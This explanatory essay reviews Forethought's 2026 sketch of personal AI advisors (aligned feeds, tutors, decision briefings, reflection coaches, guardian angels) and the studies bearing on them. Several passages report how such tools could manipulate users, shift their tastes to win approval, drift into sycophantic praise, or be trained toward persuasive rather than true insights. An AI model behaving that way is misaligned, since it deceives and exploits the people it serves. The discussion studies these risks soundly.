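# Angels-on-the-shoulder: Forethought's sketch of personal AI advisors for better decisions

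## What Forethought proposed and why

"Angel-on-the-shoulder" is Forethought's name for a customised AI tool that helps people make decisions they will still approve of later. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might cope with the arrival of very capable AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob, Oly Sourbut and Rose Hadshar set out the idea in *Design Sketches: Angels-on-the-Shoulder* (29 January 2026). They call it a rough research note, meant to draw feedback and start discussion, and warn that they have less confidence in its methods and conclusions. It reports no experiments. They describe five tools, guess at how hard each would be to build, and suggest where a builder might begin.

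An aligned recommender system picks content by whether users will later be glad they saw it, while most feeds today pick it by engagement (clicks, views and replies). A personalised learning system is an AI tutor that plans a course around one person's goals, habits and gaps in knowledge. Deep briefing gives someone facing a decision an AI-written summary of the options, tradeoffs and uncertainties, with more detail available on any part. Reflection scaffolding is an AI coach that mostly asks questions to help users see what they want and why. A guardian angel runs constantly in the background and warns users when they may be about to do something they will regret.

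*Design sketches for angels on the shoulder*, a short summary for the forum LessWrong, calls these five technologies "(overly-)specific". Forethought cares about their functions and takes no strong stance on which products would perform them.

### Decisions people still approve of later

The tools all aim at endorsed decisions, meaning decisions that people still approve of, by their own values, after time and reflection. For a feed, Forethought sets that time at weeks. An endorsed decision can still turn out badly. Someone who reads a contract carefully, knowingly takes a risk and loses money may well stand by the choice. They probably wouldn't if they had signed without reading the fine print, an example Forethought gives. That would be an unforced error, a mistake they could have avoided with information or care within reach. Later approval is an imperfect measure, because a tool that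 shapes what people believe can also shape what they come to approve of.

Some of the tools would act only when asked, such as one that prepares a briefing on request. Forethought calls this kind an angel-in-the-pocket. Strictly speaking, an angel on the shoulder acts without being asked, as a guardian angel does when it puts a warning beside a half-written email. The same tool can work both ways. For example, the learning system mostly responds to requests, but it could also propose a course when a user keeps getting confused at work.

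Forethought wants these tools to leave people with more real choice. It calls closely related tools that instead constrain or manipulate people's choices "fallen angels." The underlying technology could be nearly identical. An assistant that reads a user's mail and calendar to warn about a rash purchase has everything it would need to time a sales pitch for when the user is least able to resist it.

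Philosophers had sketched advisors of this sort years before. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software that takes a person's own moral principles as input and works out which available option fits them best. Their first example is a person who cares about the environment but throws an empty cup in the wrong bin, not knowing what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. They modelled the advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, holds all of them in view at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. But they gave up Firth's absolute standpoint, so their advisor tells people what they ought to do given their own principles. Forethought's notion of endorsement rests on the same standard.

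Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, thought that such an advisor left the user too passive. After choosing their values, users would only have to accept or reject the machine's answer, without needing to understand how it follows from those values. If the machine broke down, they might make decisions little better than before they used it. Nor would the advisor prompt users to question the values they began with. In the alternative that Lara and Deckers describe, the user proposes a solution first, and the machine responds with questions about whether the facts support the premises, whether the key terms are clear, whether the argument holds together, and how well the conclusion fits with common sense and the main positions in ethics. The system might also point out that the user has slept badly or missed a meal. The user then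 makes the final decision. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, later argued more generally that AI could outdo human instruction in making people more moral only if it aimed to increase their capacity to decide reflectively for themselves.

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor may ask questions to learn what a user values, while the Socratic assistant may ask them to test those values. Deep briefing is closer to the advisor, and reflection scaffolding is closer to the Socratic assistant. Forethought wants both. The advisor succeeds if the decision is good, though a user could endorse every choice it recommended and learn nothing about how to choose. The Socratic assistant succeeds if the user could make the next decision alone.

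### From everyday mistakes to AI risk

The case for building such tools goes back to Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security*, which Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob published in March 2025. They argued that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk today, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, but that some AI applications would reduce this risk and people could speed up their development. While AI is improving fast, even a few weeks or months might matter, because a protective capability could then arrive before the dangerous one it guards against. A single team can also speed up a helpful tool on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one may require broad agreement. Their examples already included assistants that prevent catastrophic decisions, and they suggested that someone collect datasets of known errors to help build them. They thought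 that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should make this kind of work a focus.

In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025), Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut considered the order in which AI might change the world. On one path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid self-improvement, and superintelligent systems arrive in a world much like today's. On another, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so that major unforced errors are technically avoidable by the time the hardest problems come. They considered the first path unusually dangerous and thought deliberate investment could make the second more likely. They also thought the second could go wrong if AI assistants misled large numbers of their users.

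The design sketches are an attempt to picture the tools the second path would need. Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page dates the first sketch, on collective epistemics (how a society works out what is true), to 25 December 2025, a month before the angels-on-the-shoulder sketch. An overview, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), followed on 5 February. A sketch of forecasting and scenario-planning tools came later that month, and one on coordination in April. The angels-on-the-shoulder sketch is the part of the series that deals with one person and one choice at a time.

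Forethought starts from the claim that people persistently make worse decisions than they could, and gives three causes. People know less than they could, because learning takes effort and attention is limited. They don't fully understand the situation they are in, because gathering and piecing together the relevant facts takes a lot of work. And they choose under pressure, in ways that don't reflect their considered values. Giubilini and Savulescu drew up a similar list, in which people process information badly, stray from their own principles when they judge, and fail to act on the judgements they reach.

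Forethought argues that near-term AI can narrow each gap. A tutor or a better feed makes learning easier, a briefing does in minutes what might take a team of analysts days, and a coach or a timely warning gives a hurried person a moment to think. Many serious failures, from private to civilisational, involve somebody making a decision that looks obviously bad in retrospect, so preventing even some of them would be very valuable. Forethought links this to AI risk because people are now making decisions that could shape the long-term future, and a world whose people are better informed, more in touch with their values and less prone to obvious error is more likely to make those decisions well. It adds that the tools would not be sufficient on their own.

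The early steps of the argument seem stronger than the last one. People probably make fewer preventable mistakes than hindsight suggests, because mistakes look more obvious afterwards, but few would deny that they make many. It is less clear whose mistakes matter. In Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, a follow-up from April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar describe the benefit as keeping key decision-makers from catastrophic unforced errors. They leave open whether good outcomes depend on raising everyone's judgement or on improving the very clearest thinking. If millions of people wrote calmer emails but a handful of ministers and laboratory heads ignored their briefings, most of the danger would remain even though most of the decision gap had closed.

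Some bad decisions do not come from any of the three gaps. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the proposal, *Some angel on the shoulder AI tools*, pointed out that most professional settings often fail to reward careful reasoning or reducing errors. An official who adopts a bad policy in such a setting may already know it is bad, in which case a briefing would not help.

### Endorsed decisions that leave everyone worse off

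Forethought grants that people can make decisions that they endorse but that are bad for the world. It still leans towards the view that it is better overall if people decide well by their own standards. This view is plausible for the contract and the angry email, where the harm falls on the decider or on people the decider cares about. It is much less plausible for someone whose settled aims are cruel, since better information would only make that person more effective, and it can fail even when nobody is cruel.

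Suppose two rival AI companies each have a new model and can either test it for six more months or release it now. If both test, each gets a result worth 3. If both release, each gets 1. If only one releases, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by releasing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival tests, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival releases. So both release and get 1, when they could have had 3 each. Neither company lacked information or acted in haste. Their leaders may regret the situation, but they can approve of their own choices given what the other company did. A guardian angel would have had no error to flag, and a perfect briefing would only have made the leaders more certain of their choice.

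A remedy has to change the companies' situation. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, the April 2026 part of the series, describes the relevant tools and warns that without coordination, competitive pressure will probably push developers to race. In automated negotiation, AI delegates would look for a deal that both sides accept, such as a promise to test. Confidential monitoring would let an AI auditor inspect one company's records, report to both on agreed questions and then delete the data, so that rivals could check on each other without giving away secrets. Cheap AI arbitration would settle disputes and apply penalties. In the example, a penalty worth more than 1 for breaking the deal makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does, if the auditor catches every breach. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to exceed 2.

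These tools are harder to build than most of the angels. Forethought expects that confidential monitoring will have to be very reliable to be useful, and warns that coordination tools could also help companies collude against the public or help a small group plot a coup. The claim that better decisions will get humanity safely through the arrival of advanced AI therefore depends on companion technologies that carry serious risks.

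### Why not an ordinary chatbot?

People already ask chatbots for advice, lessons and help thinking things through, and Forethought accepts that chatbots do some of this work and are getting better at it. It suggests several ways a dedicated tool might still do better. The tool could have an interface that suits the task better than an empty chat box. Its developers could train it further on the methods of expert coaches, teachers and analysts. It could gather more facts about the user's situation from mail, documents and calendars, including facts the user would struggle to put into words. Developers could judge it by what users think after careful reflection rather than by their immediate reactions. Competition from such tools might also spur the chatbot companies to improve. The last entry on Forethought's list is "Nothing", meaning that dedicated tools may turn out to be no better. In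 that case, the best strategy would be to steer the companies that make the chatbots.

That last possibility looks more likely now than it did in January. By October 2026, Meta had an assistant called Muse and OpenAI had one called Dots. Anthropic then announced Claude Duet. *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent* (Schoon, 2026) presented it as a rival to both, though it was not yet widely available. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) described the companies as competing for a place in users' daily routines. Fortune, which published Shao's article, had reported a day earlier Mark Zuckerberg's statement that over 10 million people had used Muse. TechRadar's reviewer wrote in *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* that the best thing about Dots was what it does unprompted, and that it had already spotted something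 the reviewer had missed.

Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob anticipated this difficulty in Forethought's 2025 paper. They wrote that outsiders can do the least to speed up applications that are fashionable or clearly worth money, perhaps gaining only weeks or months. Proactive assistants are now fashionable, which weakens the case for building another general one but has less bearing on narrower tools. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden were confident that developers could already build a number of very useful tools for better thinking but had not done so. People who own an assistant also don't necessarily use it to make good decisions. Siegler (2026), a mostly enthusiastic commentator, wrote in *Profoundly Proactive* in late October that most people still had no idea what to do with the new products.

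Another reader of the forum version said they already had a guardian angel. They never send a heated email because a language model drafts all their emails. A line in the model's instruction file can also tell it to check for the mistakes it tends to make. Software engineers go further, using one AI agent to write code, a second to look for bugs and a third to look for security holes. This is a good point about work that people hand over to a machine, but it doesn't apply to what a guardian angel is for, which is helping when someone makes a phone call, resigns or buys something in person.

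A large company can fairly easily copy some of the advantages Forethought lists, such as a better interface or deeper access to a user's mail. Judging a tool by users' later approval is harder to copy because it changes what the tool is for, and a company that earns money from attention has a reason not to adopt this standard.

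## Tools that choose what people read and learn

The conflict between what users approve of later and how companies earn money is sharpest in social media feeds. Forethought wants its aligned feeds to be engaging in the moment too. Its learning tutor is for people who already know what they want to understand. The tutor is much easier to test than a feed, since anyone can take it away and see what the learner can do alone.

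### How an aligned feed would work

The system would start by collecting candidate items from accounts the user follows, a "maybe read" queue of things other people recommended, well-reviewed material on subjects the user has asked about, and whatever is trending. If an item costs money, the system would pay for access on the user's behalf. It would then rate each item on several dimensions, using the item's content and other people's reviews.

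The tool needs a model of the user to choose among the items. The model would draw partly on ratings the user gives a few days after seeing something, once its immediate appeal has faded. It would also draw on what the user is naturally drawn to, which items led to other good ones or to a wasted hour, and when the user would rather have been working or taking a nap. Occasional longer interviews would bring out more considered views. Forethought wants these sources to balance one another, because a system that optimizes hard for a single measure can raise it in ways the user wouldn't want.

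Users could also, for example, ask for something light but not mindless, or for people who see things differently. Sometimes the system would suggest a walk instead of another post.

The ratings make a large difference to which items rank first. In an invented example, 80% of users who see item A in their feeds open it, but only 20% of those who open it approve of it later. For item B, the figures are 40% and 70%. A feed that maximises engagement would put A first, but one that counts approved views would put B first, because 28% of users who see B open it and later approve of it (0.4 × 0.7), compared with 16% for A (0.8 × 0.2).

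Forethought thinks current AI could attempt every step but might not do the whole job reliably. If a feed depended on five steps and each went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would go right only 77% of the time. The design also has a gap, since its goal is approval after weeks but it collects ratings after days.

### Advertising and platform resistance

Platforms that sell advertising earn more when people consume more, so they reward creators who keep people on the platform. Forethought acknowledges that this business model pays for a lot of content.

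To get around this incentive, a builder could write an add-on that filters an existing platform's feed, or could start a new platform. Existing platforms might fight the add-ons because they would reduce advertising income, at least for a while. Forethought doesn't consider the problem fatal, because users should prefer an aligned feed, at least on reflection, and big platforms would have to respond if they began losing people to healthier rivals. This seems a little hopeful, because people mostly open apps to fill idle time, without reflecting on which feed they would prefer.

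Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested an add-on of this kind, a browser extension. They analysed 9,386 people who had installed it and used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, the extension left a control group's feeds unchanged and altered everyone else's with one of five algorithms. One algorithm moved posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion up the feed, and moved insults and outrage down. Another inserted stories from 95 credible news sources.

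Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Changes this small suggest that a platform could alter its ranking noticeably without losing much advertising income. We can conclude less about add-ons, because the extension didn't work in phone apps, where most social media use happens.

The effects on users were mixed. The researchers' index of polarisation, or hostility between supporters of the two parties, fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being did not measurably change. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. These reports covered the previous two weeks, so they are the study's closest measure of how people judged the feed in retrospect.

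The algorithm that added news had the largest estimated effect on polarisation and also the largest on bad experiences. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* offers two possible reasons for the worse experiences: the team had done little testing with users beforehand, and more news about the other side may be depressing. If the second is right, a feed that selects posts by user approval would tend to drop the posts that made users less hostile.

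### Finding out what people approve of

Platforms record every click, but they rarely learn whether someone was glad, days later, to have read a post. Forethought worries that people may not know what they want from a feed, or may misjudge afterwards what was useful to them. There may also be a chicken-and-egg problem, in which a good system needs a lot of data on later approval, but only a good system will attract the users who can supply it. Forethought proposes interviewing some users in depth and training a model to predict their approval from data that is easier to get. A builder could also start with people who want the product enough to tolerate clumsy questions.

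What people click on sometimes differs from what they say they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm would have shown first, and the other was the ten newest from accounts the user followed. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political choices lower, by 0.18, and those tweets were also much angrier.

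Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about twenty for each user, by the users' own answers. Nobody used this feed. It contained less anger and less partisanship, mainly because tweets from the other political side had dropped out. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The simulation may exaggerate the problem because it had so few tweets to choose from, and people might welcome civil posts from opponents if there were any.

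Language models have made it easier to ask people what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe a feed they would like. About half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and the qualities of a good post. The rest wrote a second description, guided by written instructions about similar points. The system built a feed from each description, using a fixed set of 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants compared their two feeds side by side.

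Among those who did the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their own first description, and 23% had no preference. With written instructions the split was nearly even, at 33% to 28%. When questioned, people often mentioned something they had left unsaid. One participant wanted news of "my community" and, when the interviewer asked where that was, said northeast Ohio. Others found that the interview had narrowed their feed so much that it became repetitive.

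This is good evidence that people describe their wishes badly without help. But the study compared such a feed with one built from people's own first description, so it doesn't show that they would choose it over a commercial one. People who had done the interview rated even the feed from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suspect that the interview, which was meant to record people's tastes, made them more exacting by getting them to think about what they wanted.

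### When the feed changes the user

That change was probably harmless, but scoring a system on approval rewards it for finding others. In the invented example, item A lost because only 20% of the people who opened it approved of it later. Suppose the system can raise this to 50% by changing the user's tastes, perhaps by showing many similar items until they seem normal. The last column of the table gives a stricter score, which subtracts every opened item that the user didn't later approve of.

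| Item | Users who open it | Openers who later approve | Approved views | Approved minus unapproved views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| A, original tastes | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| A, changed tastes | 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Item A now beats B on approved views, and would have done so once its approval passed 35%. Under the stricter score, approval of A would have to pass 60%, so manipulation is harder but can still put A ahead if the system is good enough at it.

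*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, shows that training methods which treat people's preferences as fixed can reward an AI system for altering those preferences in ways people may not want. Judging each item by the tastes the user had at the start could prevent this, but it would also stop the system from introducing people to opera if they didn't already love it. The paper compares eight ways of defining the system's goal when preferences can change, and finds that each either leaves room for unwanted influence or is too cautious.

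Forethought's mix of data sources offers some protection, because a designer can see that something is wrong if a user's ratings rise while their interviews become more negative. It offers much less protection if the user's tastes really have changed, because the ratings, clicks and interviews would then all match.

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps in spring 2022 shows how a feed can respond to an attempt to help its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) later analysed it in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the app raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. It stopped doing this for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed.

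In a sample of 200,000 people, those eligible for the boost spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the control group, although only 18% of them received a clip. Eight weeks after the campaign, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the app had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. These people's reactions to the clips gave the algorithm new data, and it then recommended more celebrity videos, games and anime, and less news and fewer videos about books. The clips may also have advertised the celebrities, but that would not easily explain why the mix of recommended videos shifted for weeks. This suggests that the algorithm's learning caused at least part of the shift. The algorithm seems to have detected an existing taste, which is a milder effect than creating one.

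The result matters for Forethought's idea of a feed that sometimes tells people to take a break. A feed that maximises engagement treats this suggestion as another video and uses the person's reaction as data about what keeps them watching. The suggestion can work only if the system counts the user leaving as a success.

None of these four studies followed people over a long period to measure whether they still endorsed what they had seen weeks earlier. Stray and colleagues followed people for months but asked about their experience of whole platforms. Popowski and colleagues asked about particular posts, but within a session of about 40 minutes. Someone could combine the two approaches fairly cheaply by running a feed for six months and asking users each week about a few posts from the month before.

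### Feeds that users can already adjust

Parts of the design already exist on Bluesky, a social network whose open protocol lets outsiders build feeds. In March 2026 Bluesky introduced Attie, a separate app that uses Anthropic's Claude to build a feed from a user's description of the posts they want. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* reported that the app was invitation-only. Jay Graber, the Bluesky co-founder who led the work, contrasted Attie with platforms that use AI to keep people scrolling.

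In July, Attie gained a research mode called Quests, which analyses trends and communities on the network. Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026) linked this to Bluesky's slowing growth and need for new revenue. Mitchell's *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites* (2026) reported that by mid-October users could also build games, polls and quizzes and publish them as websites, though it still called the tool experimental. 24matins' *Attie* (2026) noted that Bluesky had 47 million registered users and was looking for more engagement. Even a company that gives users control of their feeds faces some of the pressure that Forethought describes.

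Attie works from a request the user makes in advance, which can differ a good deal from what the user is glad to have seen afterwards. Making good requests also takes effort. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) let 15 Bluesky users build feeds in plain language over several weeks. The participants found new content and felt more in control, but building feeds took more work than they were used to, and some struggled with it. Their comments favoured a mix of deliberately built and engagement-based feeds.

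MySky, another Bluesky feed, is such a mixture. Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, described it in AT Protocol's *MySky* in September 2026. By default it gives equal weight to how likely the user is to engage with a post and how constructive the post is, and users can change both weights. It had over 60,000 daily users, so there is some demand for a feed that shows how it works. Neither the two weighted scores nor the number of daily users measures whether people are later glad they read a post.

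### A course built around one person

The personalised learning system begins with a conversation about what the user wants to learn, why, and by when. It maps the subject, including the background knowledge each part requires, and tests the user if the gaps in their knowledge aren't already clear. Then it writes a curriculum. For a modest goal, this might be a short programme that adapts the best existing material, explains points of confusion and adds exercises. For a field the user wants to follow, AI agents could keep checking for new developments.

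In Forethought's sketch, the system would also "follow users around" their digital environments to learn about their work and habits. It could prompt them to study at regular times, offer a next step when they have attention to spare, or put a lesson in their news feed. As they progress, it would reassess them and revise the plan.

Each part seems feasible to Forethought, but making the full system reliable would take a lot of work. A builder could start with one piece, such as a tool that makes an existing course more interactive, or a database of what good educational resources teach and whom they suit. The work of mapping a subject could then serve many learners.

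### Explaining or doing the work

Trials of AI in education have mostly tested single lessons and assistants, not whole systems like this one. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), searched more than 800 papers relevant to schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Students did better at maths practice, programming and writing while they had the AI, but results were mixed when they later worked without it. Tutors that reasoned through a problem step by step looked more promising than general tools that gave answers.

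A November update, also called *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), raised the number of causal studies to 52. Five of the new studies tested student tools in American schools, where the earlier review had found no such studies. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but that neither use helped consistently.

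More favorable summaries of the research deserve caution. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pool the results of many studies of AI in education. All of them reported positive findings, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that clearly shows the difference between explaining work and doing it for someone. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, with a tutor version that followed teachers' guidance and gave hints but not the answer, or, in the control group, with only their notes and textbooks. During practice, the chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who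 had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group.

The hints prevented the harm but produced no clear gain on the exam. Gregory Kestin and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025). In their trial, 194 Harvard physics students took one lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The students were motivated and attended a selective university, and they were tested soon after the lessons. Both trials used models from 2023. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in maths and physics, which should improve a tutor's explanations, but they are also better at doing students' homework for them.

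Forethought hopes that learning will feel "effortless", but this hope fits the evidence badly. Fesler and colleagues found that AI can make study easier and more pleasant but reduce deeper thinking. After a month with an agreeable tutor, a student may sincerely approve of the course and still be unable to solve the problems alone. A tutor that optimises for such approval could drift towards easy lessons and praise, a form of sycophancy. Forethought suggests that builders might begin with tools for an organisation's existing training programme, which seems sensible, particularly if the programme already ends with an exam that people take without help.

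## Tools that brief people and help them reflect before a decision

A decision about a job is harder to mark than a maths exam, because nobody finds out how the other choice would have gone. Forethought suggests building a first reflection tool around questions such as whether to take a new job that would mean moving cities. This question also suits deep briefing. Suppose Ana has an offer from a firm four hours away. Her partner works where they live now, her father is ill nearby, and she has a week to reply.

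### A brief on the job offer

The briefing tool would start with a short conversation with Ana about the decision and what matters to her. It would then search her email and other files for facts she might not think to mention, such as a notice period in her current contract, and research rents and the new employer.

Next it would look for precedents, such as how couples tend to fare when one of them moves for work. It would list everyone with a stake in the decision, what they want and how much power they have. Ana's partner could refuse to move, while her father has a lot at stake and almost no say. The tool would then estimate how things might turn out, propose options beyond yes and no, look for their weak points and revise them. It would look up missing facts that are easy to find, and add ways of finding out the rest to the list of options, such as asking to work from the new office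 for two weeks before answering.

Some invented numbers illustrate why the extra options matter. Suppose the move would leave the couple $8,000 better off in the first year if Ana's partner found similar work at once. Six months without pay for the partner would reduce their income by $14,000, leaving them $6,000 worse off. On money alone, the move breaks even when the chance *p* of finding work at once satisfies 8,000*p* = 6,000(1 − *p*), which gives about 43%. If Ana negotiates a $5,000 relocation payment, the couple would either gain $13,000 or lose $1,000, and the break-even chance falls to about 7%. Ana would learn from a good brief that asking for the payment is worth more than spending another evening researching her partner's job market.

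The brief would set out the best options and the tradeoffs between them, and show how confident the tool is about each point. Ana could expand any section, or rerun the analysis assuming a longer job search. Forethought expects people to sanity-check the results at first, so the tool wouldn't have to weigh everything correctly. It suggests builders start with choices that many people face in similar but not identical forms, such as buying a second-hand car or finding somewhere to live.

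### A coach that asks about the move

Even a perfect brief could leave Ana stuck, because she may not know whether she wants the job or only thinks she should want it. Reflection scaffolding is for such problems. The coach would use her journals, voice notes and conversations to build a psychological map of knowledge and hypotheses about her, and store it locally, encrypted. Ana and the coach would agree on the kind of support she wants; for example, she might ask it to challenge her reasoning about her career but leave her father out of it.

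The coach would let Ana do most of the talking. Now and then it would repeat back something she had said, ask a question or object to something that seemed wrong. It could also help her plan an experiment, such as a weekend in the new city, and check in afterwards. Forethought doesn't intend the coach for mental health crises, so the coach should recognise one and refer her to experts.

In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of such a map, using the example of a job offer that requires relocation. Their agent sorts a person's thoughts into three categories and asks questions about them without offering solutions. The categories are internal (feelings and values), external (facts, constraints and other people) and experiential (what happened before). Each thought scores 1, plus 1 for every supporting detail, and the agent adds up the scores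 in each category. Suppose Ana writes three external thoughts with four details between them, one internal thought about guilt with no details, and nothing about her past. Her scores are 7, 1 and 0. With a set probability, the agent asks about the neglected category, perhaps how an earlier move went. Otherwise, it asks her to say more about a thought with little detail, such as the guilt.

The researchers tested the agent on 128 people who were in the middle of a big life decision. Half used it, and the other half used an agent with the same language model and aims but no map. People who used the mapping agent combined analysis, emotion and experience more in their writing, and felt better supported in considering all three. The other agent drew nearly everyone towards analytical language. The study measured how people reflected but did not track what they decided.

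A map of someone's psychology can also be wrong. *AI for life strategy advice* tested eight AI tools and set-ups on a summary of its writer's life and goals, and scored the replies from −5 to +5. Auren, a commercial coach, got −2 for concluding on little evidence that the writer was spread too thin. Another set-up also got −2, after declaring that the writer's goals were a defence against grief, a diagnosis that treats any disagreement as further evidence. The best reply scored +4 and gave the writer a new view of their own motives that still seemed important weeks later. The scores reflect one person's taste, but a coach that stores hypotheses about its user would have many chances to make the same mistake.

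### What has improved since January

In January 2026 Forethought named two main obstacles to deep briefing. Much of what matters in a real decision is hard to put into words, and models gave standard advice for standard situations but did worse the more the answer depended on details.

Forethought expected commercial pressure to help with the first problem, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced proactive assistants, a sign of that pressure. There is also some evidence that a structured tool picks up context better than a plain chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health app. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent that prepares people for medical appointments. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as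 more comprehensive, better fitted to each patient's health context, and about equally safe. The agents' users also more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But they answered right after the conversation, so the trial doesn't show whether their appointments went better. An assistant also can't search for what Ana has never written down, such as how her father sounds when she mentions leaving.

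AI advisors still have difficulty with unusual situations. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that AI advice would move people closer to the saving and spending recommended in standard economic models. But the AI had trouble adjusting spending after a shock to income, and Ana would need that adjustment if her partner were out of work for six months.

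A reader of Forethought's April article *The good, the bad and the ugly* thought the problem went deeper, because AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, as in mathematics and coding, and helps much less with philosophy, long-range strategy or even economics. The reader still couldn't give an AI a paper from an unfamiliar field and trust its judgment of the paper's conclusions, and had seen almost no progress on this while AI improved rapidly at mathematics and coding. The essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* attributes a similar view to Wei Dai, a writer whose concerns about AI and philosophy Forethought also cites.

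The essay traces the problem partly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a checker confirms its final answer. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. This training can therefore teach a model to sound sure. When OpenAI tested its models on factual questions about people, o3 made up answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. The same training may also narrow the range of ideas a model produces, although researchers dispute this. But it also gives models skills that open-ended work needs, such as holding a long argument together.

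The objection applies most strongly to the part of Ana's brief that explains what her choice is really about, since no later event will settle whether that explanation was right. Forecasts of rents or of her partner's job search can improve because events eventually show whether they were right, and the essay describes forecasting as the easiest of these weak areas to fix. According to another comment on Forethought's article, AI's main contribution will be clerical, through checking claims and tracing them to their sources. Much of a brief is this kind of work.

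### When a satisfying answer is wrong

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls the resulting danger epistemic misalignment, where a tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth and they can't tell. The cause is Goodhart's law. Optimising hard for a measure can raise it without serving people, as with a feed scored on approval. If developers train a coach on whether users found its insights helpful, training may favour persuasive insights over true ones, and the users it persuades will report that it helped.

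Early tools can mostly rely on the underlying model's general good sense. The danger grows when developers push for excellence without a way to recognise it. This can cause harm even if nobody intends it and the AI isn't seeking power. In Forethought's most extreme example, humanity might hand the universe over to digital minds that are not conscious, or mistreat ones that deserve moral concern.

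Forethought says it has no clear picture of the solution. It calls for theoretical work on what it means for a tool to be well calibrated on questions with no known right answer, and for practical studies of how current tools fail. People could also start collecting human judgements about wise decisions now, since this takes human time however fast AI becomes. Self-play, in which a system learns by practising against itself, might also help if researchers can find a version that leads reliably towards the truth. AI judges could grade the answers, but small errors in the first judge might grow as later systems learn from it. Forethought also wants outsiders to be able to audit these tools, and suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money focus on testing them in public.

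Most of this is a research agenda. For personal decisions, the closest thing to a correct answer to check against is still what users think a year later.

### What happens when people take the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group, who had also received advice. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% followed it. Discussing a problem left people feeling slightly worse than chatting about hobbies did, but the groups' well-being no longer differed by the follow-up.

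Well-being after three weeks is a poor test of a decision like Ana's, because the downsides of moving come before the benefits. The trial is more useful as a warning that people may treat the top option in a brief as an instruction.

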